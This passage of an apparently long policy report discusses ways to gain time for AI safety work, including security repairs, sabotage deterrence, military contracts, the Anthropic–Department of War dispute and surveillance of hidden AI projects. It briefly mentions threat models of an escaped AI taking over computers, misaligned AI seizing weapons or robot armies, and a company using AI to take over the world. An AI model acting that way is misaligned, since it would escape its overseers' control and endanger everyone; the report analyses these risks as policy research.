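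Security repairs don't slow a rival's AI research, but they help a paused leader in other ways. Some close holes in software that AI companies use, which makes those companies harder to steal from. Repairs also leave an escaped AI with fewer computers to take over. And if hospitals and power companies can withstand attacks that use the models rivals will release in six months, the leader's government has less reason to demand stronger AI for protection, so it can accept a longer pause.

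### Removing attack material from training

An open-weight developer could lengthen the repair period by making its model worse at hacking. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Its staff had found that hacking ability rose during training without anyone trying to teach it, partly because general coding data contained security material. They removed that material from two stages of training and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

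*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released version solved 81% of tasks on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real flaws, while a version without the cuts solved 90.5%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%, so the cuts removed only about a sixth of the improvement. Moonshot had gained 57 points in roughly three months, and at that pace 9.5 points is about two weeks of progress.

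An attacker may not have to wait even that long. DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, and people can retrain an open-weight model to restore some of what its developer left out. Still, Moonshot is one of the few developers to publish such a comparison, and it shows that removing data has some effect. According to Maier, Moonshot also says it aims not to let open-weight models advance the state of the art in AI hacking. Moonshot says its model remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. If every open-weight developer made that gap a rule and let outsiders check it, defenders could at least count on three months to prepare.

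### Deterrence by sabotage

Repairs and better security don't stop a rival from advancing. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states can deter each other from racing by threatening sabotage. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state rushing to dominate others through superintelligence would either lose control of its AI, endangering every country, or keep control and have its rivals at its mercy. The rivals therefore have reason to sabotage the project either way, by means ranging from covert cyberattacks that degrade training to armed strikes on data centres. Every state expects this, so none dares to rush. Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage is easy enough that the great powers are already in this situation.

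MAIM would restrain the United States as much as China, whereas in Plan B of *AI 2040* the United States sabotages China to secure its own lead. If MAIM worked, the threat of attack could gain both sides years without anyone having to carry it out. A careful leader could pause for safety work without fearing that a rival would race ahead. But that depends on whether states can see each other's projects, damage them and keep the conflict small.

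Satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't show what its owner has achieved inside. A government would have to judge a rival's unreleased models early enough to act. A leader that paused to do safety research could look as if it were racing in secret, because it would stop releasing its best models while its chips kept running at full power. To avoid an attack, it might have to let the rival's inspectors in. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend more openness about data centres. They also class watching rival projects and choosing the thresholds for a response as "wicked problems", which lack a clear test of success.

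**Damaging a rival's project.** Zero Energy shows that AI can break into a well-defended network without human supervision. Delaying a national AI project for long is much harder, because developers keep backups and can investigate an attack and fix the weakness. Suppose each successful attack delays the rival by a month, the first attempt has a 60% chance of success, and each later attempt has half the chance of the one before. Even an endless series of attacks would then gain only 1.2 months on average.

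The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, malicious software that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel. It damaged about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010. Iran replaced them, and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing. A few months' delay might matter more in AI, since the leader may need only that long. But the leader would have to know when to attack, and an early success would make later ones harder.

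Threats of cyberattack are also hard to make believable. A government can test a nuclear weapon publicly and still have others like it, but if it reveals how it would get into a rival's data centre, the rival will fix the vulnerability. A rival that sees no evidence may doubt the threat and race anyway.

**Keeping the conflict small.** MAIM requires a state to strike before the danger is certain, whereas mutual assured destruction requires it to respond to a nuclear attack, which is hard to mistake. The victim may not know who attacked, or whether the intruder it has found is a spy or a saboteur. A data centre may also run services for banks and hospitals, so an attack could do much more harm than the attacker intended. Hendrycks and colleagues propose reducing these risks by having states agree on the steps of escalation in advance and building data centres far from cities. Both would help,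 but agreeing on the steps requires some of the trust needed for a treaty, which could gain the time without the threat of attack.

Deterrence by sabotage also conflicts with preventing theft. SL5 is meant to protect a company from sabotage as well as theft, so an American company that reached it would be largely safe from Chinese cyberattacks. China could then no longer use the threat of cyberattacks to deter the United States and might turn to physical threats. A government that relied on MAIM would have to leave its own AI projects open to disruption, which might also leave them open to theft. A leader that wants time for safety work should make guarding its models the priority.

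### When offensive skill spreads

A government that wanted the option of sabotage would need AI systems that are very good at it, and other people could end up with those systems. The NCSC says attackers now use software designed for testing an organisation's own defences. Stuxnet spread to tens of thousands of computers that had nothing to do with Iran's centrifuges. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools it had obtained from the US National Security Agency. Within a month, the WannaCry attack used one of them and disrupted hospitals across England. Microsoft had published a fix two months before the attack, but many organisations hadn't installed it.

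Losing an AI model built for sabotage would be worse than losing a single sabotage tool, because the model could find new flaws after defenders fixed the old ones. It would also be unusually hard to contain if it were misaligned.

Even a programme that never leaks may provoke the rival. If China caught American hackers inside its data centres, it would have little reason to hold back. It would probably respond by improving its security and building its own AI hackers. The United States would then face a more capable attacker and find it harder to check whether China was keeping an agreement.

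When a government's AI finds a flaw in common software, the government has to choose between reporting the flaw and keeping it secret for an attack. Software makers now repair flaws so quickly that a secret one may not stay usable for long. If they fixed a tenth of the government's remaining secret flaws each month, half would be useless in under seven months. Until a flaw is fixed, it also exposes computers in the government's own country, perhaps including the leading AI company's network, where a rival could use it to steal the model.

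## Military work as a way to gain time

Cyberattacks on a rival's data centres might gain a few months. Some researchers and executives hope that AI could gain years by giving one country or a group of allies a military advantage that nobody can challenge. That country or group could then safely slow its own AI development, because a rival that caught up still couldn't coerce it. It could also offer the rival a generous deal, and destroy the rival's data centres if the rival cheated.

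Amodei's and Aschenbrenner's 2024 proposals are versions of this plan, since both call for gaining strength before making a deal. In Amodei's, which Carlsmith describes as an "entente" strategy, a coalition of democracies would use threats and rewards to bring other countries into a global system for governing AI.

In their roadmap, Greenblatt and Larsen suggest that AI labour could help develop missiles and drones to destroy data centres, and missile defences to weaken a rival's nuclear deterrent. A country with such weapons might extend its lead enough to avoid rushing through the period when AI rapidly improves itself. In the extreme case, the work could include exotic technology such as nanotechnology, though Greenblatt and Larsen hope that won't be necessary. They call weapons research obviously dangerous, partly because misaligned AI could seize the weapons.

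### Why nuclear weapons still matter

A country would probably need a decisive strategic advantage to force a nuclear power to stop developing AI. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines this as the ability to get one's way across every kind of power indefinitely. Better tanks and drones would not be enough. In a November 2025 interview with Rodriguez for 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace points out that the US economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's. The United States still has limited influence over Russia on anything Russia considers vital, because a confrontation could turn nuclear.

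To remove the threat of nuclear retaliation, a country would have to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once, disable the networks that carry the order to fire, or shoot down nearly every missile. AI could help with each of these, for instance by searching satellite images for mobile launchers, combining readings from thousands of undersea sensors, or finding flaws in command networks.

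Submarines are the hardest to find. They can stay underwater for months, seawater blocks radar, and they are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. Winter-Levy estimates that one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker would have to destroy every submarine. If an attacker has an independent 95% chance of destroying each of a country's ten submarines at sea, it has only a 60% chance of destroying all ten. To raise that to 99%, it would need a 99.9% chance against each submarine.

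The defender can also respond with fairly simple technology, such as playing recordings of submarines through underwater speakers, hiding launchers under netting and building decoys. Nobody can test a first strike on the real target, so a president would have to risk a nuclear war on an untested plan.

Very fast progress could weaken these protections. As an illustration rather than a forecast, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *AI and International Security*, imagine that AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. The following decade would bring a century's worth of progress, and submarines that navies expected to use for decades might no longer be able to hide. Winter-Levy worries about shorter periods in which one side's AI improves faster than the other side can adapt. The threatened side might not notice, because its rival could get better at analyzing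 existing satellite data without doing anything visible.

But armed forces need time to adopt new technology. Former US Navy Secretary Richard Danzig told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well the military absorbs it. A six-month lead in AI gives little advantage in war if the armed forces take five years to adopt the technology. A company with a short lead is therefore unlikely to give its government a decisive advantage before the lead runs out.

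Nuclear deterrence also protects a country that slows down. If China's missiles could deter a United States with much better AI, American missiles could also deter China if it took the lead. The United States could then accept a pause without building new weapons, because it would have less to lose if China caught up. Nuclear weapons are less useful against lesser threats, such as pressure on an ally, and they are no defence against misaligned AI that a rival has built. Even so, a country could make a delay easier to accept by protecting its own submarines and command networks, which would not threaten anyone. Missile defences are more likely to provoke a rival, because they make the rival doubt that it could retaliate.

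### What a rival might do as it fell behind

A decisive advantage may be impossible, but a rival that fears one could still attack before it is too late. Patell and Guest call what the rival fears "trampling", meaning that the United States uses its advantage to threaten another country's survival. As a rough rule, the rival has reason to attack first if:

chance of being trampled × value of survival > expected loss from war

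Suppose the rival thinks there is a 30% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would get it, and a 40% chance that the United States would then use it to destroy the rival. The combined chance of being destroyed is 6%. If the rival values its survival at 1,000 units, its expected loss from waiting is 60, so it would prefer a war in which it expected to lose 50. If American promises reduced the 40% to 20%, the expected loss from waiting would fall to 30 and the rival would wait. If instead the United States raced openly for dominance, and the rival raised the 50% to 80%, the expected loss would rise to 96. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a plan to gain strength first could cause the war it is supposed to prevent.

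Promises of restraint are hard to believe because a country that behaves well among equals may behave differently once nobody can stop it. Its leaders also change, so one president's promise would have to bind the next. Patell and Guest suggest measures such as public commitments and writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications for how AI models should behave. They think these could help if the rival is unsure what the United States can and will do, but they expect reassurance to be very hard if the rival is certain that the United States is about to gain overwhelming power.

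A private company can add to the rival's fear even without a military contract. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers saw Google DeepMind's abilities, including AlphaGo's skill at the game of Go, as an extension of American state power. A company that takes on weapons research makes that view more accurate.

Experts disagree widely about how likely a preventive war is. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, but no country has attacked a nuclear-armed rival to stop it from developing a new weapon. A rival that falls behind is more likely to race harder than to attack. If it skips safety tests to keep up, the leader could have less time for safety work despite having more weapons.

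### From strength to restraint

The United States had a similar advantage from 1945 to 1949, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons. It didn't use them to force the Soviet Union to stop developing its own. Winter-Levy says American leaders didn't want another war and thought the public wouldn't tolerate an unprovoked nuclear attack.

Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States offered to give up its bombs once an international agency controlled all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union refused, partly because it would have had to accept controls while the United States still had the bombs. The United States kept building more, and its four years of overwhelming superiority brought neither an agreement nor a slowdown. After the first Soviet test in 1949, President Truman ordered work on the much more powerful hydrogen bomb.

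A more encouraging example is President Nixon's decision in 1969 to end the American biological weapons programme without waiting for other countries. The United States could safely do this partly because its nuclear weapons already deterred attack, and it remained secure even though the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own programme. But the American military had little use for biological weapons, whereas advanced AI would help with almost everything it does.

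A government may also find it hard to know when it is strong enough to slow down. In another interview with Rodriguez, Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first US policy on autonomous weapons, notes that governments can count tanks and aircraft but can't easily tell whose algorithms are better. A government unsure of its lead has a reason to keep adding to it, so a plan that postpones restraint until the government feels secure may postpone it indefinitely.

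### Speed, seizure and power

Scharre doubts that countries are in an arms race over AI spending, since AI accounts for only about 1% of the US defence budget. He worries more about a race for speed. If one side's weapons can react without waiting for a person, the other side will feel pressure to automate too. Automated trading has caused sudden stock market crashes, but an exchange can halt trading while people work out what went wrong. Nobody could do the same in a "flash war", Scharre's term for the military equivalent. Armed forces that relied on AI in this way would want every new model as soon as possible, so they would resist a delay more strongly.

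Autonomous weapons would also make a misaligned AI more dangerous. If it controlled a robot army, it could use force directly instead of having to trick or persuade people into using force for it. Greenblatt and Larsen point out that the work of building such an army may be unusually easy to check. A developer might therefore give the job to AI systems that it wouldn't trust with safety research. But the developer would learn little about whose orders a drone will follow in a crisis by testing whether it can hit its target.

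Military pressure may also weaken safety standards. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that AI companies use the idea of an arms race to replace established safety engineering with looser methods. It contrasts this with the work of Chauncey Starr, who helped build the atomic bomb and later became a pioneer of risk analysis. During the nuclear arms race, Starr proposed limiting deaths from nuclear power to 100 a year per million people. He thought engineers should estimate risks and society should decide which to accept. An arms race therefore doesn't have to lower standards, but a company that accepts weaker tests for a military customer may find it harder to insist on strict ones before it builds its next model.

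Carlsmith's chief worry about restraint is that it could concentrate power, especially if one country or coalition enforces it through AI-powered military dominance. He worries about democracies doing this too. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any, but no neutral body could do the same for AI in both the United States and China. If either country became dominant, it could decide who may build advanced AI while owning the most advanced AI itself.

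A company could also end up with that kind of power. The roadmap's list of ways to stop competitors after handoff includes the leading company building a military and taking over the world.

Carlsmith also takes seriously the opposite danger, that democracies slow down and an authoritarian government gains permanent dominance. To limit abuse of power, he suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies and putting time limits on their authority. But these safeguards would work only if the country with the strongest army chose to obey them.

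### Anthropic and the Department of War

In 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, fought over how much control a company keeps when the military uses its AI. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the dispute in detail. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The department gave the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 they signed an agreement worth up to $200 million.

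Anthropic let the military use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. Its terms always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but only the contract enforced these limits. Once Anthropic had delivered a model, it could neither see what the military asked it nor switch it off.

In autumn 2025 the Department of War demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) says that fully autonomous weapons might one day be vital to national defence, but that today's AI is too unreliable to control them. Amodei had offered to help make it more reliable, and the department had not accepted. He considered mass domestic surveillance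 incompatible with democratic values even where it is legal.

The department's spokesman said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The two sides were therefore arguing mainly about who should decide. An official later told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said in one meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. A commander could not realistically wait for a supplier's permission during an operation.

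On 24 February, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" at a meeting with Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused on 26 February. He noted that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a security risk and the other as essential to national security.

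The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments that relied on it. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

The formal designation, which reached Anthropic by letter on 4 March, was narrower. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the designation affected customers only when they used Claude directly in work for the department, and that Anthropic would sue. On 4 March, the department's negotiator was still telling Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement.

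Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because the department had relied on two different laws. The courts reached opposite conclusions. On 27 August, the District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. It found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism and had given it no chance to respond first. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The court still considered the department free to choose another supplier.

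On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the department in the other case. The majority found "ample support" for treating Claude as a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that the same two judges had used their questions at a hearing in May to stress how unpredictable AI is. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues, more practically, that the military faces too much uncertainty if an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

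On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in late November. For now, the September ruling lets the department keep Claude out of its systems, even though the California court found the wider ban on business with Anthropic unlawful.

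### How much influence the work brought

One argument for military work is that it gives a careful company influence over how the government uses AI. Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified networks, but this didn't protect it once it disagreed with the Pentagon. Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other suppliers, none of which had raised such concerns.

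Anthropic regained some influence when it had something the government couldn't easily get elsewhere. Less than six weeks after the ban, the company announced Claude Mythos, which it had already described to officials at several agencies. By mid-April, Anthropic and the White House were discussing ways to work together, and news reports said the National Security Agency had started using the model. The government seems to have returned because of Mythos's cyber abilities, not Anthropic's earlier service.

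A company that wants to slow down will lose its influence in a long pause if that influence depends on having the best model. Becoming essential to the military is also risky, as Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act showed. If the military were counting on a company's next model, the government might try to force the company to finish it.

The dispute was about how the military uses AI, not how fast companies develop it, so it is only indirect evidence about lead time. But the department wouldn't accept limits on two uses of AI, even though it said it didn't want either use, so it probably wouldn't let a supplier hold back its next model for safety work.

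Standing firm did win Anthropic some allies. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists supporting briefs from employees of OpenAI and Google, retired senior military officers and 149 former judges. But Anthropic told the court it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

### Whether to accept military work

| Choice | Possible benefit | Main drawback |
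|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The company doesn't add to an arms race | A less careful company may take the contract |
| Accept with limits | Contact with officials and some control over use | The government may punish the company or replace it |
| Accept freely | Steady access and income | The military may come to depend on each new model, and the company has no say over its use |

Refusing military work gains little time if other companies take it, as eight had by May 2026. Setting limits on the work has the same weakness unless several leading companies insist on them. Anthropic's limits might have held if OpenAI had refused to sign without similar ones. Accepting the work without limits may keep a company on better terms with officials, but by early December no company's military work had led the government to slow AI development.

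Accepting military work with limits is probably the best choice for a company that wants to gain time, as long as the work makes a delay easier. Securing command networks and repairing software do this by giving its government less reason to fear a pause. Autonomous weapons and missile defences make a delay harder because they give a rival more reason to race. The company should agree on its limits before the military depends on its models, and it has to be willing to lose the contract over them.

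## Surveillance work and its costs

A government that slows its own AI development wants to know that nobody else is continuing in secret. It can monitor machines by counting chips, measuring how much power data centres use and checking what they compute. This mostly affects companies. It can also monitor people by tracking what researchers work on, whom they write to and what they buy. A short pause requires little monitoring of people, because building dangerous AI still takes many chips. In a long slowdown, each year governments can rely less on monitoring chips.

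### From chips to people

Scher and colleagues point out that as training methods improve, inspectors would have to look for clusters a third as large each year to maintain the same level of safety. The draft treaty's limit of 16 H100 chips for unmonitored clusters would have to fall to about five chips after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. Governments would then need to watch ordinary people's computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable even if possible.

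The alternative is to control research so that the methods stop improving. If a ban cut progress to a tenth of its old pace, the limit would take ten years to fall to five chips. Supporters of a ban can therefore argue that watching a few thousand specialists spares everyone else from surveillance. But progress also comes in jumps, and a small group could make the next one. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone saved about two years' worth of computing power.

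*Introducing Plan A* treats the same trend as a reason to hurry. Once people can train dangerous AI on the kind of computer a university owns, rivals can't trust any agreement, because anyone could hide a few such machines. Preventing this might take "authoritarian-seeming interventions", so the plan is to finish the safety work first.

Watching researchers will also reveal less as AI takes over research. Scher points out that a secret project now needs both experts and chips, but may later need only chips. Governments would then want to check what people ask AI systems to do, which means reading people's conversations with those systems.

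### A hidden project of 40 people

Suppose a state hides 40 researchers and 100 H100 chips in an ordinary office building. The chips cost about $3 million and use roughly as much electricity as 100 American homes. On Scher and colleagues' optimistic assumptions about chip speed, the chips could reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about four months. That much computation isn't very dangerous today, but if methods kept improving threefold a year, after four years the same chips could do what takes 8,100 chips today.

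*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that inspections would struggle to find well-hidden data centres with strong operational security. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests looking for signs of spending on expensive AI projects, but a state could hide a few million dollars in almost any budget.

The watchers would therefore have to look for the people. They might search for researchers who stop publishing, leave a job without taking another, move to the same town or start using encrypted messages. This would require employment, bank and travel records, and probably the messages themselves. Most people who matched would have innocent reasons, such as starting a company or caring for a sick parent.

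Scher and colleagues give rough head counts for the groups a government might watch. The table combines these counts with a hypothetical detector that flags 90% of the project's members and 1% of everyone else. Its figures are based on the generous assumption that all 40 members belong to the group under surveillance.

| Group watched | People | Innocent people flagged | Share of flagged people in the project |
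|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff of leading AI companies | 5,000 | 50 | 42% |
| People who attend top AI conferences | 70,000 | 700 | 5% |
| Staff of the main chip companies | 1 million | 10,000 | 0.4% |
| People with basic AI skills | 10 million | 100,000 | 0.04% |

If the state recruits unknown graduates, watching only the first group finds none of them. Watching the last group would mean monitoring 250,000 people for each project member.

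The watchers could do better with a stricter detector, because catching one member may expose the rest. A detector that flags only 10% of the 40 members and one in 10,000 innocent people would flag about four members and seven innocent people among 70,000 conference-goers. It would have a 99% chance of catching at least one member if each member makes mistakes independently. If the state gives all 40 the same good cover story, the detector may miss them all.

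Real screening has been far less accurate. The CIA and the National Security Agency require their staff to take polygraph tests, though Scher notes that scientists have not established that the tests are reliable. In 2003 the US National Research Council considered a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees that included 10 spies. A polygraph set to catch eight of the spies would also fail nearly 1,600 innocent people.

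A false alarm may lead to an interview, a search or a lost job, and in some countries prison. If clearing one person took an investigator two weeks, clearing 700 would take about 30 years of working time. AI could do it much faster, but only by examining more of each person's private life. Alignment researchers would be among the most closely watched, because their work often resembles research that a ban would forbid. Some might leave the field, which would slow the safety work that the pause is meant to allow.

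A false alarm about a country can do far more damage. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq partly because their intelligence agencies wrongly believed it was hiding weapons of mass destruction. In a slowdown, a similar mistake could end the agreement or lead to an attack on a data centre.

### Finding the project with less intrusion

The project's own members could report it without any surveillance. If each of the 40 members had a 2% chance of doing so in a given year, there would be a 55% chance of at least one report within a year and a 91% chance within three years. The 2% figure is invented, but governments can raise the real chance. Scher suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families, and rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which has paid over $2 billion since 2010 to people who report financial crimes.

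A state can also choose loyal people and threaten their families. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, yet it ran for about 15 years before a senior scientist defected in 1989 and revealed its scale to Britain. AI would make secrets easier to keep. If AI systems replaced 36 of the 40 researchers in the example, the yearly chance of a report would fall from 55% to 8%.

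Another option is to check the training code on large, declared clusters for unfamiliar methods. A hidden project with 100 chips may invent a better method but still need thousands of chips to benefit from it. Scher considers this check especially valuable because it stops the project from scaling up its discovery on monitored chips. The check doesn't work against a project that has enough chips of its own.

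Governments can also pay specialists to do other work. From 1994, an international centre gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful research to do, so they had less reason to sell their skills. A similar offer would suit AI researchers who lost their jobs because of a ban, and it would give a government a reason to stay in touch with them without reading their messages.

### What else the tools would find

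A surveillance system that can find 40 people hiding their research can also find a group of the same size planning a protest, because both groups meet privately, avoid official channels and try not to attract attention. In the 1960s the FBI tapped Martin Luther King's phones because it suspected communist influence on him, then used what it learned about his private life to try to discredit him.

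Governments are already using AI for this kind of work, or trying to. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had banned a user, probably connected to a Chinese government body, who wanted help with a proposal for tracking Uyghurs. The proposed tool would have compared travel bookings with police records and warned officials when people they considered high-risk were traveling. A search for AI researchers gathering in one place would use much the same data. In the United States, Axios reported in March 2025 that the State Department planned to use AI to search the social media of tens of thousands of foreign students and cancel the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas. Neither report shows how accurate the tools were, but they show that officials in China and the United States, the two countries that would lead a slowdown, want to use AI to single out people by their background or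 opinions.

*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article published by the CIA, describes a similar overlap, in which counterintelligence officers could use crime-prediction software to predict where foreign spies will operate. According to the article, AI is also likely to make it cheap to collect information by technical means while flooding the world with disinformation and noise, making human sources more important. This is another reason to rely on whistleblowers.

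Surveillance used to need a lot of staff. In 1989 East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time employees for 16 million people, and they still couldn't read everything they collected. AI systems could read all of it, and unlike human officers they may never refuse an order or leak a file. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that AI systems loyal to a head of state could help surveil, censor and target opponents, and eventually make a coup possible. AI companies may struggle to rule out such uses by contract, as Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War showed.

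Emergency powers also tend to last. Leicht expects part of each government overreaction to an AI crisis to stay in force. A government could then use its best AI to monitor anyone trying to build a competing system, which would help it keep its control over AI.

### Safeguards and how they have worked

AI inspectors that report only breaches have been proposed for checking companies' code, and they could also read users' conversations. Companies already scan conversations for forbidden uses, such as help with weapons. Scher thinks they could easily scan for AI research too, but would find it very hard to prove to outsiders that they had checked every conversation. Users may also disguise their requests.

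Even a reviewer that works perfectly does not settle who decides what counts as a breach. In 2021 Apple announced a system that would compare photos being uploaded from iPhones to its cloud storage with a list of known child abuse images, and alert the company only if it found several matches. Critics objected that governments could demand that Apple add other images, such as political ones. Apple dropped the plan the next year. An AI reviewer would be even easier to redirect, because its operator could change a written instruction instead of assembling a list of images.

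Reliable lie detectors would have the same weakness. *Plan A by AI 2040* discusses the scenario's hope that they would stabilise agreements, since officials who refused the test would need an excuse. But the same pressure to take the test would apply to citizens being questioned about an illegal newspaper.

**Independent oversight.** US intelligence agencies began collecting Americans' phone records in bulk after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and from 2006 a secret court approved the collection. The public learned of it only through leaked documents in 2013. The next year the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, reported finding no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015. Oversight therefore worked, but only after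 the leak. In January 2025 President Trump removed three of the board's members, leaving it without a quorum.

Leicht would give civilian agencies, Congress and outside evaluators some of the authority, so that intelligence agencies can't claim to be the only ones who understand the danger. International oversight is also possible. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, but Scher notes that no country has ever used this right.

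Congress passed the Patriot Act six weeks after the 2001 attacks and set 16 of its surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. It renewed the power behind the phone records programme several times, and that power lasted until 2020. An expiry date forces a debate, but officials can always argue that the danger remains, and in an AI slowdown lasting decades they may be right. A stronger rule would also require the government to delete the data and shut down the tools when its authority ends. Deletion would be harder to verify than the shutdown of a data centre, because inspectors could hardly prove that nobody had kept a copy of the files.

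### Two views of the apparatus

Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse a system for tracking chips and researchers. They reply that the current course is more likely to lead to authoritarian rule, because perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence. They also note that governments already inspect nuclear plants, restrict nuclear research and spy on a large scale.

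A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040* wants to go further than tracking, by limiting advanced AI knowledge to researchers with security clearances and making it a serious crime to share it. One of the scenario's co-authors was open to this if someone could reduce the downsides, but worried that it would make AI risks harder for the public to judge. Outsiders can't check a government's claim that a model is safe if discussing how it works is illegal.

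Carlsmith, who supports restraint, calls the apparatus needed to rule out secret research "extremely scary", much more so than the checks on computing power, even if AI helps to protect privacy. A critic of the AI Futures Project's plan thinks those checks are dangerous too, because they would let governments read almost everything people do with AI. At the plan's upper limits, there would be no promise to delete users' data on about 99.9% of the computing power for running AI. The critic adds that governments could drop the remaining privacy rules without affecting the rest of the deal.

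One of the plan's authors replied that surveillance would be worse under Plans B, C and D, where fewer companies and countries would have advanced AI and the public would know less about it. He said Plan A could still work if a much larger share of AI use were private. That concession is useful, but it leaves open what would make the two governments keep the privacy rules. Each could enforce limits on the other's AI while spying on its own citizens.

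The disagreement depends partly on how people weigh lasting tyranny against extinction. Suppose an extra year of delay lowers the risk of extinction by one percentage point, but the surveillance it requires carries a 2% chance of permanent authoritarian rule. If someone considers such rule half as bad as extinction, the two cancel out. Nobody knows the real numbers, but they surely differ between measures. Rewards for whistleblowers and code checks on large clusters add little risk of tyranny. Reading the messages of ten million people adds a lot, and it might still miss the 40 people who matter.

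Governments could also reduce the need to watch people by limiting chip production. *Additional research for Plan A* discusses a version of the plan that would be easier to enforce because it mainly limits computing power rather than improvements in methods. A commenter who had worked on *AI 2040* thought this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Hidden projects would still benefit from better methods, but they would have fewer chips to divert. The two governments would have to give up much of the economic boom expected under Plan A.

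## Whether the time gained would go to safety

A developer that gains six months from chip controls, better security or an agreement can use them to make its AI safe or to get further ahead. Every strategy for gaining lead time depends on whoever holds the lead spending a good part of it on safety. Otherwise, these strategies may only help one side win a race.

The events of 2026 partly support the assumption. Leading companies stopped some of their work for safety reasons, but only for days or weeks at a time.

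### Reasons to slow down and reasons not to

The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly asked for a slower pace, so ignoring a danger in their own models would embarrass them. They also have a selfish reason to stop if they think their next system might kill everyone, including them.

Staff could also put pressure on AI companies, which depend on a few thousand specialists whom any rival would hire. More than 1,300 people signed the July letter on pacing AI research. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. But they were trying to restore a chief executive, not slow the company down, and many of them owned shares whose value depended on its growth. The people who care most about safety may also leave. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists OpenAI's head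 of safety systems and a former leader of its safety teams among several recent departures.

The main reason for a company not to slow down is that it bears most of the losses from its own pause, while everyone shares the reduction in risk. Its customers may move to a rival with a better model, and its investors may object. In their November proposal for shared limits, Altman and Greg Brockman argued that a company holding back alone can lose ground, and said that OpenAI's own pauses had hurt its competitive position, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). A leading company that is unsure how long its lead is may not dare to give up any of it.

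Governments have similar worries, and chip controls and military work gain time for them as much as for companies. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that in September President Trump ruled out "putting on brakes". He said the United States was far ahead of China and would stay there. Under that policy, time gained over China goes to safety only if American companies choose to use it for safety.

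### OpenAI's two pauses

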